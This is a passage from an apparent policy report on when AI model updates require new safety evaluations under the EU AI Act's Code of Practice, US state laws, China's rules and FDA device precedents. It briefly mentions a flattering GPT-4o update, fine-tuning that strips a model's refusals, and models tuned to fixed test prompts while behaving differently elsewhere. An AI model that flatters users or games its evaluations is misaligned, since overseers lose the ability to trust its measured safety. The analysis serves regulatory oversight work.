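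It is less clear when an update counts as being on the market. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes how developers try out new versions on real people before an official release. They enter unreleased models on public comparison sites, send a share of their users' requests to the new version or give selected business customers a private preview. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". Providers of high-risk systems have a regulated procedure for such tests, but there seems to be none for general-purpose models. If a trial on a small share of users counts as a release, the developer has to assess the new version first. If it doesn't, the developer could expose many people to a version it has not finished assessing. OpenAI ran such a trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o before the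 Code existed.

### The six-month update

Small changes can add up even if none of them is material by itself. The Code therefore has a second trigger based on time. A developer must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
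- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one that the developer has already assessed.

Because of the first exception, the report on an unchanged model never expires under this rule. The six-month limit mainly catches the accumulated effect of changes the developer considered too minor to report individually. The second exception makes sense for companies that replace their best models every few months, but the Code does not cover a launch that is delayed after the developer has relied on the exception. The rule stops applying to older models once the company sells a better one, even if many customers still use them, and only the "materially undermined" test still applies to those models.

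Every updated report must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The hospital needs this information, but the developer must send the report to the AI Office and does not always have to publish even a summary. The regulator could therefore know that the January report on Larch was out of date while a buyer was still reading it on the company's website.

### A voluntary code and binding duties

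Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, and the Code is one way to show that they do. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission focuses on checking whether companies that sign keep their commitments, and it may reduce a fine to take account of those commitments. A company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information, including about changes it makes to its models after release.

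The Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, written before that date, describes a gradual approach in which the AI Office planned to continue its technical discussions with providers and use its formal powers where discussion was not enough. According to the same page, most of the relevant providers had signed the Code.

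A "reasonable grounds" legal standard needs a regulator that can examine a company's reasoning and, if necessary, rerun its tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for that work. The report recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

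### The same model or a new one

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and it remains the same model whatever its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers constantly compress models, merge them and train one on another's output, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

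Larch-0110 and larch-0512 are therefore two versions of one model. If the May training had legally created a new model, the developer would have needed a complete new Model Report before selling it. Instead, it has to update the existing report only if the training materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. But for as long as the model exists, the developer must keep the documentation up to date and assess the risks continuously, so it cannot treat the January assessment as final.

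The broad reading may also give providers more time to bring updated older models into compliance. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to do this for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, and the guidelines apply this deadline to such models throughout their lives. A model released in early 2025 and trained further in 2026 would apparently keep the 2027 deadline, even if its behaviour had changed a great deal. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

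### When another company changes the model

The guidelines distinguish training by the original provider from training by another company, such as a hospital group that further trains a model with public weights on medical records. A company that alters another provider's model, called a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the altered version if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

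The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetical step. If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a modifier reaches the one-third threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Modifiers often don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. If the original is a model with systemic risk, they then use a third of the level at which the Act presumes such risk, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For other models, they use a third of the Commission's threshold for calling a model general-purpose, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

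The Commission made the criterion relative because training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. Ordinary further training doesn't change the model's size, so the criterion becomes a comparison of data. If the developer trained the original on 10 trillion tokens, the hospital group would have to add more than about 3.3 trillion to meet the criterion. A set of medical records containing 100 million tokens would be 0.001% of the original data, less than 1/30,000 of the amount required.

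The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, since most companies that adapt models do not take on a provider's duties. A company whose modification of an ordinary general-purpose model meets the criterion has to document only that modification. If the original model carries systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

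The criterion is a reasonable test of who should write the paperwork for a substantially retrained model, but a poor guide to whether a safety evaluation still holds. The fine-tuning experiments that weakened safety training show that a model's refusals can change without anything resembling a second training run. A company that removed a model's refusals with a small set of examples would stay far below the one-third compute threshold, so nobody would become the provider of the altered version, even though the original refusal rate would no longer describe it. The Commission could still act, because its underlying test refers to systemic risk and it calls the compute figure only indicative. The original provider might also have to update its own report if it learned that people were using copies altered in this way.

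### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems. These systems include AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The rules apply to a complete product with a defined purpose. Before selling one, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

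A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and has to do the assessment. Schnurr notes that, under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, companies do not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

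Schnurr illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. Several milder changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the latest 12 months of applications, lower the score needed to reach the shortlist, or use the system for all vacancies instead of only entry-level ones. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer version. That last change resembles Larch's May update. In law, larch-0512 is the same model as before, but a hiring tool that switched to it could still need a new assessment.

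The definition does not clearly settle another of Schnurr's examples. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and one of them rates each patient's risk before surgery. Two others use that rating, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its ratings on newer patients, as it had planned from the start, and they become more accurate. But the ward system was tested on the old ratings and may now raise its alarms too late. No vendor has made a substantial modification, yet nobody has assessed the combined system used to treat patients.

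The rule exempts planned changes. Article 43(4) says so explicitly for systems that keep learning after release: changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This is a legal version of the drift bound that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed, since the provider declares a permitted range and needs a new assessment only if the system leaves it. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how much change to plan for. A broader plan makes the first assessment harder but later ones less frequent, and if the assessor accepts a plan that is too broad, the provider can change almost anything without a new assessment.

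Some high-risk systems also need a certificate from an independent assessor, called a notified body. Under Article 44 of the Act, a certificate lasts at most five years for systems covered by product-safety laws and four years for those on the list of purposes. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements. Like certificates for cryptographic modules, these can expire even if nothing has changed. But most providers of systems on the list will never hold one, because the Act lets them do the conformity assessment themselves.

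None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The postponement does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

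Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, which is relevant to its warnings about burdens on industry. But its main request, for official lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, would help regulators and buyers as much as vendors. The paper suggests sorting changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the people responsible for oversight. The scheme includes reconfigured filters and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities.

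### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

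The law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. Each developer therefore sets its own threshold in advance, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer violates it. A developer could still choose a lax threshold, but critics could at least quote it and compare it with those of its competitors.

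The Californian trigger also differs from the EU's Code in that it requires a large developer only to publish a summary of the assessments its own framework called for. If the framework required no new tests after an update, the law would not add any.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, but developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Such an incident can undermine a model's evaluation even if the model has not changed.

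Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, regardless of how anyone defines a material change. An auditor could ask why a company classified a particular update as minor, which might otherwise go unquestioned. But a model such as Gemini 3.7 Flash could be released and retired between two audits, and auditing a company does not replace testing each version it sells.

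### China's filing rules

China regulates the public service more than the model behind it. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under rules from 2022, the provider must report changes to the filed information within ten working days. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee added technical requirements under which providers should reassess a service after an "important" update to its model.

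In China, as in California, whether an update requires a new assessment depends largely on how one adjective is interpreted. Unlike in the EU, the provider reassesses after the update and may report a change that users already have. The Chinese assessment also gives great weight to whether a service produces politically prohibited content, so a new one might provide little information about the dangerous capabilities that the EU's Code covers.

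### Four updates under each rule

The table applies the main rules to four updates. For the Code, it assumes a model with systemic risk. For the high-risk rules, which have been postponed, it assumes that the product has passed its first assessment and that the update is made after the rules take effect. The one-third criterion applies only if a company other than the original provider makes the change.

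| Rule | New instructions | Further training | New tool | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Only if they undermine the case for accepting the risks | Likely, if abilities or tendencies change materially | Likely, if it adds materially to what the model can do | Yes, if the case relied on the filter |
| EU high-risk rules | If unplanned and they affect compliance or purpose | If unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Probably, unless planned | Probably, unless planned |
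| EU one-third criterion | No | Only above a third of the original compute | No | No |
| California SB 53 | By the developer's own published criteria | By the developer's own published criteria | By the developer's own published criteria | By the developer's own published criteria |
| China's 2024 requirements | Probably not | If "important" | If it amounts to an "important" model update | Probably not |

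A change to the system prompt is the update most likely to go without a new assessment, because it needs no training, doesn't change the model's name, and can sincerely be regarded by a developer as a matter of tone. The March rewrite of Larch's system prompt made the model more forthcoming about medicine. The Code would have required the developer to update its Model Report only if it had reason to think the change undermined its case on a systemic risk, and without a new refusal test it might not have had such a reason. Because a Model Report has to include the system prompt, the AI Office's copy would have been out of date from March, possibly until the next six-month update.

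The duty to reassess is best tied to the developer's argument, as the example of a loosened filter shows. If the developer had justified Larch's release by its low score on viruses with all safeguards removed, loosening the filter would not affect that argument. If it had instead conceded that Larch could provide dangerous information and relied on the filter to keep that information from users, the change would remove the argument's main support. This distinction is becoming more important as models cross capability thresholds and developers have to rely more on safeguards.

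### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague terms with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation. It applies when an update moves a model's benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly changes how often it refuses a fixed set of requests or gives it a dangerous ability that it lacked before.
- A drift trigger requires an update to the documentation. It applies when the model's answers to a large collection of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit while its name stays the same.
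- A component trigger requires the provider to log and disclose the change within a fixed period. It applies whenever the provider modifies the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, computing budget or certain other parts of the service.

They describe their numerical thresholds as illustrations only, and leave open which behaviours matter most and how much drift is too much.

The component trigger is the easiest to justify. A provider knows when it has edited its instructions, so it doesn't have to measure anything or judge whether the change is important. With a log of these edits, the hospital would have learned in August that Larch's instructions had changed in March. Providers may object that detailed entries would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, but an entry could give the date and the component without quoting the new wording. The number of entries is a more serious problem.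 A provider that adjusts a filter every day would produce a log that few buyers would read, so someone would still have to pick out the changes that matter.

The capability trigger is circular, because the developer has to test the new version to find out whether testing is required. A short screening test before the full evaluation would solve this, much like the lighter tests the Code already expects developers to run at set points in a model's life. But the screening test has to be large enough. Suppose two versions both refuse 96% of harmful requests on average, and the developer tries each on a different random set of 100. The results will differ by three percentage points or more over a third of the time by chance alone, so a three-point threshold would send many harmless updates to full evaluation.

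The choice of baseline also matters. If each update is compared with the previous version and a five-point drop in the refusal rate triggers a re-evaluation, a developer could make five updates that each lowered the rate by four points. The rate would fall by 20 points without a re-evaluation. If each update were compared with the last fully assessed version, the second would trigger one, because the rate would have fallen by eight points.

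The outside monitors in the fingerprinting studies already measure drift, so this trigger would not depend entirely on the provider's honesty. These monitors can also react to a change of hardware alone, so it makes sense for drift to require only a documentation update, which takes little work if the alarm turns out to be trivial.

Abraham and Bucknall raise the main objection to their own scheme, which is that providers would tune their models to the tests. This is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for meeting it. As with fingerprinting, a developer that knows the questions can keep the answers to them steady while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers who check every update against the same 1,000 prompts will naturally fix the failures they can see. Changing the prompts regularly or giving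 trusted outsiders a private set would reduce the problem but, as Abraham and Bucknall accept, would not remove it. Scores on new prompts also can't be compared with scores on the old ones, so the developer has to keep the last assessed version in working order and run it on the new set too.

The objection is strong against the capability and drift triggers but weak against the component trigger, which involves no test that a provider could tune a model to. A provider could evade the component trigger only by concealing a change, which a regulator can treat as a clear breach of the rules. The "materially undermined" test is also hard to game, because nobody can optimise a model against an unspecified standard. This is the best argument for keeping that test alongside numerical triggers, which would set a minimum that developers could not dispute.

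One part of the scheme needs redrafting before a legislator could use it. Abraham and Bucknall link the capability trigger to a possible reclassification under Article 25 of the AI Act, and describe the one-third criterion as guidance on that article. But Article 25 covers responsibility for high-risk systems, while the criterion is used to determine who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. A capability trigger for general-purpose models would fit better under Article 55, which they also cite and which requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk.

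They also propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. At least one developer has already enforced terms that could restrict benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. Outside testers who use a private set of prompts to check for drift would need protection from such clauses.

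## Equivalence: when an earlier evaluation may stand in for a new one

A developer that has changed a model can test the new version or show that the old results still cover it. Larch's developer did neither in May, so larch-0512 counts as unassessed. Treating a changed model as unassessed by default needs justification, because one could instead presume that it is as safe as the tested version until someone finds a problem.

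### Why the burden falls on the developer

The argument for "unassessed" as the default has three premises:

1. An update can change how safe a model is.
2. Nobody can reliably predict from a description of the update whether it has done so.
3. The company that made the update can test the result more cheaply than anyone else.

If these claims are true, the company should produce the evidence. Until it does, nobody should treat the old evaluation as covering the new version.

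The flattering GPT-4o update and the fine-tuning experiments show that updates can change safety. Most updates are probably harmless, but providers make a lot of them. If 95% of updates are harmless and a provider makes 20 a year, the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testing can be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely. If an update has a 1% chance of causing harm, a $5,000 screening test that would catch the problem pays for itself if the harm would cost more than $500,000.

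The type of update gives some indication of its effect, since compression did much less damage than further training in Duan's experiments. But neither Duan's prediction program nor OpenAI's expectations for GPT-4o were reliable enough to replace a test.

Larch's developer can test what the model reveals about viruses more easily than the hospital can, because it already has the exact version, the test questions and the scoring program. The hospital would have to write its own questions, and the terms of service might forbid it to use them. However, Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that only the organisation using a system can sample its own requests and observe how its staff check the answers. The developer should therefore supply the evidence about viruses, and the hospital should supply the evidence that its doctors catch Larch's mistakes. The hospital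 also needs the developer to announce changes so that it knows when to look again.

The company that can test most cheaply should have to produce the evidence of equivalence. Because that company also gains the most from a finding of equivalence, a regulator or buyer should be free to reject its evidence.

Re-testing need not delay safety fixes, because the label "unassessed" only describes the evidence and doesn't forbid release. A developer can release an urgent repair at once and test it afterwards, if buyers' rules allow it.

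The hardest objection to answer is that buyers learn nothing from a label attached to nearly every product. The remedy is to label individual results and let developers keep any evidence that an update has not affected.

### Reusing part of an evaluation

Under Reynolds's approach, an update reopens only the conclusions that depend on something it changed, which avoids both repeating every evaluation and assuming that nothing has changed. The paper is about projectibility, meaning whether evidence from observed cases justifies a particular conclusion about unobserved ones. It describes each piece of evidence by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered.

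Evaluators can often reuse their task definitions, marking schemes and evidence about unchanged parts of a workflow. Conclusions about the model's outputs need new evidence if the tested version has changed materially. The appropriate amount of new testing depends on the stakes, how much the provider discloses about the change and how broad a claim the evaluator wants to make.

For Larch's May update, the developer could rerun the same virus questions on larch-0512, with the same marking scheme and 50% threshold. Much of the cost of a good test comes from writing and checking it, so a rerun should cost far less than the original.

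Reynolds works through an invented example in which a law firm tests an AI research assistant. The firm will accept defects in up to 3% of memos after a lawyer has reviewed them. It tests 200 requests of each of two kinds:

- For questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable, one final memo has a defect. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 2.35%, so the evidence supports this use.
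- For questions about reasonable notice, 18 final memos have defects. The true rate is almost certainly above 3%, so the evidence defeats this use.
- For a later version of the model, the firm has no observations, so the claim is unresolved.

These verdicts are more useful to the firm than a single label for the product. The firm could authorise the first use on condition that the model stays frozen, or that the firm repeats the tests after a specified kind of update. If the provider won't let customers freeze a version or tell them what has changed, Reynolds recommends a narrower or conditional authorisation. Models may sometimes change too quickly for the intended use to be practical, but that doesn't make evidence about an old version apply to a new one.

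It is hard to know which parts are really unchanged. Suppose the hospital has measured how often its doctors catch Larch's errors, and its checking procedure stays the same after the May update. If larch-0512 makes fewer obvious mistakes but leaves out important facts more often, the doctors may catch a smaller share of its errors. Reynolds describes the same problem with lawyers, who easily spot an invented citation but may not notice a missing one. So evidence about human checking depends partly on the model, even when the people and their instructions have not changed.

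### What makes a safe reference model

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most detailed equivalence rule for general-purpose AI. The rule reduces the work for models that are no more dangerous than ones a company has already dealt with. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties for models with systemic risk, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the rule as a broad clause that helps keep the Code focused on the frontier.

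Appendix 2 starts with the model used for comparison, which it calls a safe reference model. A model has this status for one systemic risk at a time, so it could be a reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. It must meet three requirements:

- Either it went on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its developer has found the risk acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
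- The company relying on it knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the company has the weights and everything else it would need to carry out a full assessment.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The date in the first requirement lets a company use as its reference a model that nobody has assessed under the Code. But a new model can rely on such a reference only if it is no more capable than a model from mid-2025, so most new products from frontier companies do not qualify.

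### Three conditions for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for a risk if it meets three conditions. First, the company must look for new risks and find no materially different way the harm could happen. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-relevant capabilities, within a "negligible margin of error". The company may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that the company could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

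A version of larch-0110 with compressed weights would probably qualify. Larch-0512 might not, even for biological risk, because its extra training in programming may have raised its general scores by more than a minor amount. The rule suits smaller, cheaper or repaired models better than upgrades.

The weak point is that the benchmarks cover only capabilities. For tendencies and safeguards, equivalence depends on whether the company *knows* of a relevant difference, and a company that has not repeated its refusal tests will not know of one. Ignorance can therefore count in the company's favour, which partly reverses the burden of proof. The Code limits the problem by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for missing information and measurement error, and the company must justify its claim of equivalence in the Model Report. Requiring a short test of tendencies and safeguards alongside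 the capability benchmarks would be safer.

If any difference within the statistical "margin of error" counted as negligible, a company could make equivalence easier to claim by using a smaller test. Suppose two versions each score about 31% on a benchmark of 400 questions. Treating their results as independent samples gives a 95% margin on the difference of about 6 percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to show that the scores are within 2 points of each other. To show this with 95% confidence, and an 80% chance of success when the versions are truly equal, the company would need about 9,200 questions per version, or fewer if both versions answered the same questions.

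### What the status removes, and for how long

A "similarly safe or safer" model is exempt from several duties in the European Commission's text:

- The company need not have independent outside evaluators test it for that risk before release.
- After release, it need not give outside evaluators free access to study that risk.
- If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company need not update the Model Report every six months.
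- The company need not publish a summary of the Model Report.

The Code contains no general exemption from the company's own testing, although it refers to "reduced" parts of the assessment without specifying them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might apply the rule. The developer would run lighter evaluations to confirm that the model stayed within established bounds, simplify its reporting and monitor for unexpected behaviour. It would still fully assess any risk for which the model did not qualify for this lighter treatment.

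A reference model can lose its status, for instance if an incident shows that its risk was never acceptable. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete every part of the assessment it skipped. Gemini 3.7 Flash was a current product for only eight weeks, so a model with a similar lifespan could be replaced long before this deadline.

The Code may also require action sooner, because serious incidents involving a "similar model" are grounds for updating a Model Report, and the Code's definition of "similar" includes safe reference models. An incident involving the reference model could therefore oblige the company to revisit the dependent model's report within a reasonable time. For labelling purposes, a model supported only by equivalence becomes unassessed on the day its reference model fails, even if the company has six months to correct its documentation.

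### Ten versions, each close to the last

Equivalence becomes much weaker evidence if each new version can serve as the reference for the next. Suppose a rule lets the score on virus questions rise by up to 2 percentage points per update, and Larch's developer releases ten versions that each use the full allowance:

| Version | True score | Rise since the previous version | Rise since version 1 |
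|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | – | – |
| 2 | 33% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 39% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 49% | 2 points | 18 points |

Every comparison passes, but the tenth version scores just below the 50% threshold, and an eleventh could exceed it. The first version was far below that threshold, so a reader relying on the January score would be wrong by 18 points. In general, if each step can raise the score by at most *m*, version *n* can differ from version 1 by up to (*n* − 1) × *m*.

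This is the worst case. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the score by 2 points, the typical drift after nine updates would be about 6 points (2 × √9). But small changes are likely to go in the same direction, because customers want more capable models and complain about unnecessary refusals.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in software that makes medical predictions. They call it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where a series of drugs can each be almost as good as the last while the standard gradually falls. In their framework, an update from version *f* to version *f*′ is acceptable if:

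*m*ₖ(*f*′) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − *ε*ₖ for every measure *k*, and *m*ₖ(*f*′) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one.

Here *m*ₖ is performance on measure *k* and *ε*ₖ is the tolerated loss on that measure. The new version must perform better on at least one measure, and its performance must not fall by more than the tolerated loss on any other.

The drift can occur even when each update must improve on at least one measure. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues used two measures: the share of sick patients the software identified and the share of healthy patients it cleared. They tolerated a loss of 5 percentage points on either. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measures swapped places each time. If a regulator approved eight such updates in a row, both measures would fall by 5 points.

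In the simulation, testing each update only against the last approved version consistently led to bio-creep. Two policies kept it under control by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with *all* previously approved versions. When proposed updates alternately improved and deteriorated, testing only against the original version let performance vary widely, because a later version could lose everything its predecessors had gained and still pass.

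For a safety evaluation, it is essential to compare the new version with the last fully assessed one, because that is the version whose risk somebody accepted. Comparing it with the versions in between also protects customers who rely on improvements made in those versions.

Repeated testing also raises the chance that a bad update will pass. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, a developer that submits nine bad updates has a 37% chance of getting at least one through. Feng and colleagues therefore limit errors across the series of tests, which makes each test stricter. Their guarantees assume that the patients and data stay much the same over time. That assumption would often fail for a general-purpose model whose users keep finding new uses for it.

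### Whether the Code allows a chain

Appendix 2 is better read as ruling out a chain of comparisons, though it does not explicitly prohibit one. A reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", unless it was released before July 2025. If the provider skipped parts of that process for version 2 because it resembled version 1, version 2 has not met this requirement. Version 3 would then have to be compared with version 1, so the total drift could never exceed one tolerated margin.

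The rule on lost status supports this reading. When a company's reference model no longer qualifies, the rule requires the company to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies that the process was left incomplete for the model relying on equivalence. Under the Code's glossary, comparisons between models also refer to a single version, so Larch's developer could not use the whole Larch family as its reference, or treat a version trained in 2026 as a pre-July 2025 model just because the original had the same name.

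A company could argue instead that version 2 becomes a valid reference as soon as the AI Office receives its Model Report. The exemption from outside testing is part of the Code's own rules for evaluations, so a model that properly used it has arguably completed everything the process required. But under the Code, readers should interpret its terms in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. An interpretation that let ten small changes add up to a large unassessed one would defeat that aim. Adding a sentence to the Code could settle the matter by stating that a model that has relied on equivalence for a risk cannot be a reference for that risk.

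A company may still move its reference forward by fully assessing a later version. If Larch's developer assessed version 5 at 39% and again judged the risk acceptable, version 5 could serve as the reference for version 6. The drift since version 1 would remain, but the developer would have measured it and compared it with the threshold.

### Medical devices and their predicates

US regulation of medical devices allows chains of equivalence. Most regulated devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), under which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device. Some chains go back to devices sold before 1976, which never had to go through this review.

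*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how a technology can change gradually over repeated clearances. Each device may differ slightly from its predicate in its materials or power source, or be intended for a different part of the body. According to the article, this process has been blamed for clearing some well-known failures, including metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes.

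A chain can start from very little evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. One of them, Mersilene Mesh, dates from before 1976 and has 183. The FDA's website had no safety information on the two oldest of the 11 and no summaries for six others. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without details and contained no clinical data.

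AI devices use the same route. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 such devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. It cleared 159 of them through 510(k). Manufacturers cited 141 different main predicates, of which 137 had themselves come through 510(k), and more than a third were not machine-learning devices. The median review took 151 days, compared with 372 for new types of device that had no predicate. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to find something to be equivalent to. (The FDA also accepts change plans agreed in advance, which avoid some repeat reviews.)

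Two studies from January 2023 examined whether devices tend to have problems when their predicates did. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* concerns Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious kind, which indicate a high probability of death or other harm to health. US rules allow manufacturers to use devices with such recalls as predicates. Of 127 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021, 56 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. That percentage alone doesn't show a higher risk, because the sample included only recalled devices. The study therefore also used matched controls, and found that devices whose predicates had Class I recalls had 6.4 times the controls' risk of a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

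*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* covers 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, of which 11.4% had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.31 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. Fewer than 1% of devices were in that group, and the interval around the estimate was wide, from 2.84 to 15.77 points. Recalls were also slightly less common when the newest predicate was older, possibly because faults in an older device have had more time to appear. If so, a model released last month would be a poor reference even if its test results were good.

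Neither study proves that a device inherits its predicate's fault. The old and new versions may both fail because some types of product are harder to make safely. Recall figures also don't show that full review would have prevented the failures. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that 510(k) devices accounted for 97.3% of recall events. But it also found that a device with premarket approval, the FDA's more demanding review, had a 32.0% probability of being recalled over nine years, compared with 12.6% for a 510(k) device. Premarket approval is mainly for high-risk devices, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

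The association with recalled predicates is still strong enough to justify checking every descendant when a reference fails. The EU's Code is stricter here than the US device rules, because a model that loses its status as a safe reference can no longer support other models after six months. But outsiders will find the Code's chains of reference harder to trace. Researchers could study device recalls because the FDA publishes documents naming most predicates. A company that relies on equivalence under the Code explains its choice of reference to the AI Office but doesn't have to publish even a summary, so a buyer may never learn which older model's evaluation supports the model on sale.

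## Evaluation intervals in developers' safety policies

Fixed deadlines for new evaluations limit the drift that a series of small updates can cause, and several developers adopted them before any law required it. These developers' policies are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since September 2023.

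### Elapsed time and effective compute

In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) said it would test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run.

Effective compute measures a model's improvement by the extra training compute that would have produced it without better methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a *K*-fold increase as the improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks that would come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by *K*. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before the developer turns the model into an assistant.) Suppose earlier Larch models gained 3 percentage points on a set of biology questions each time the developer doubled the training compute. If a new pretrained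 model scores 6 points higher, it has gained the equivalent of two doublings, so *K* = 2² = 4 and an evaluation is due, even if the developer only doubled the compute and got the rest of the gain from better data. The result depends on which tasks the developer tracks, and Anthropic called the measurement an open research question.

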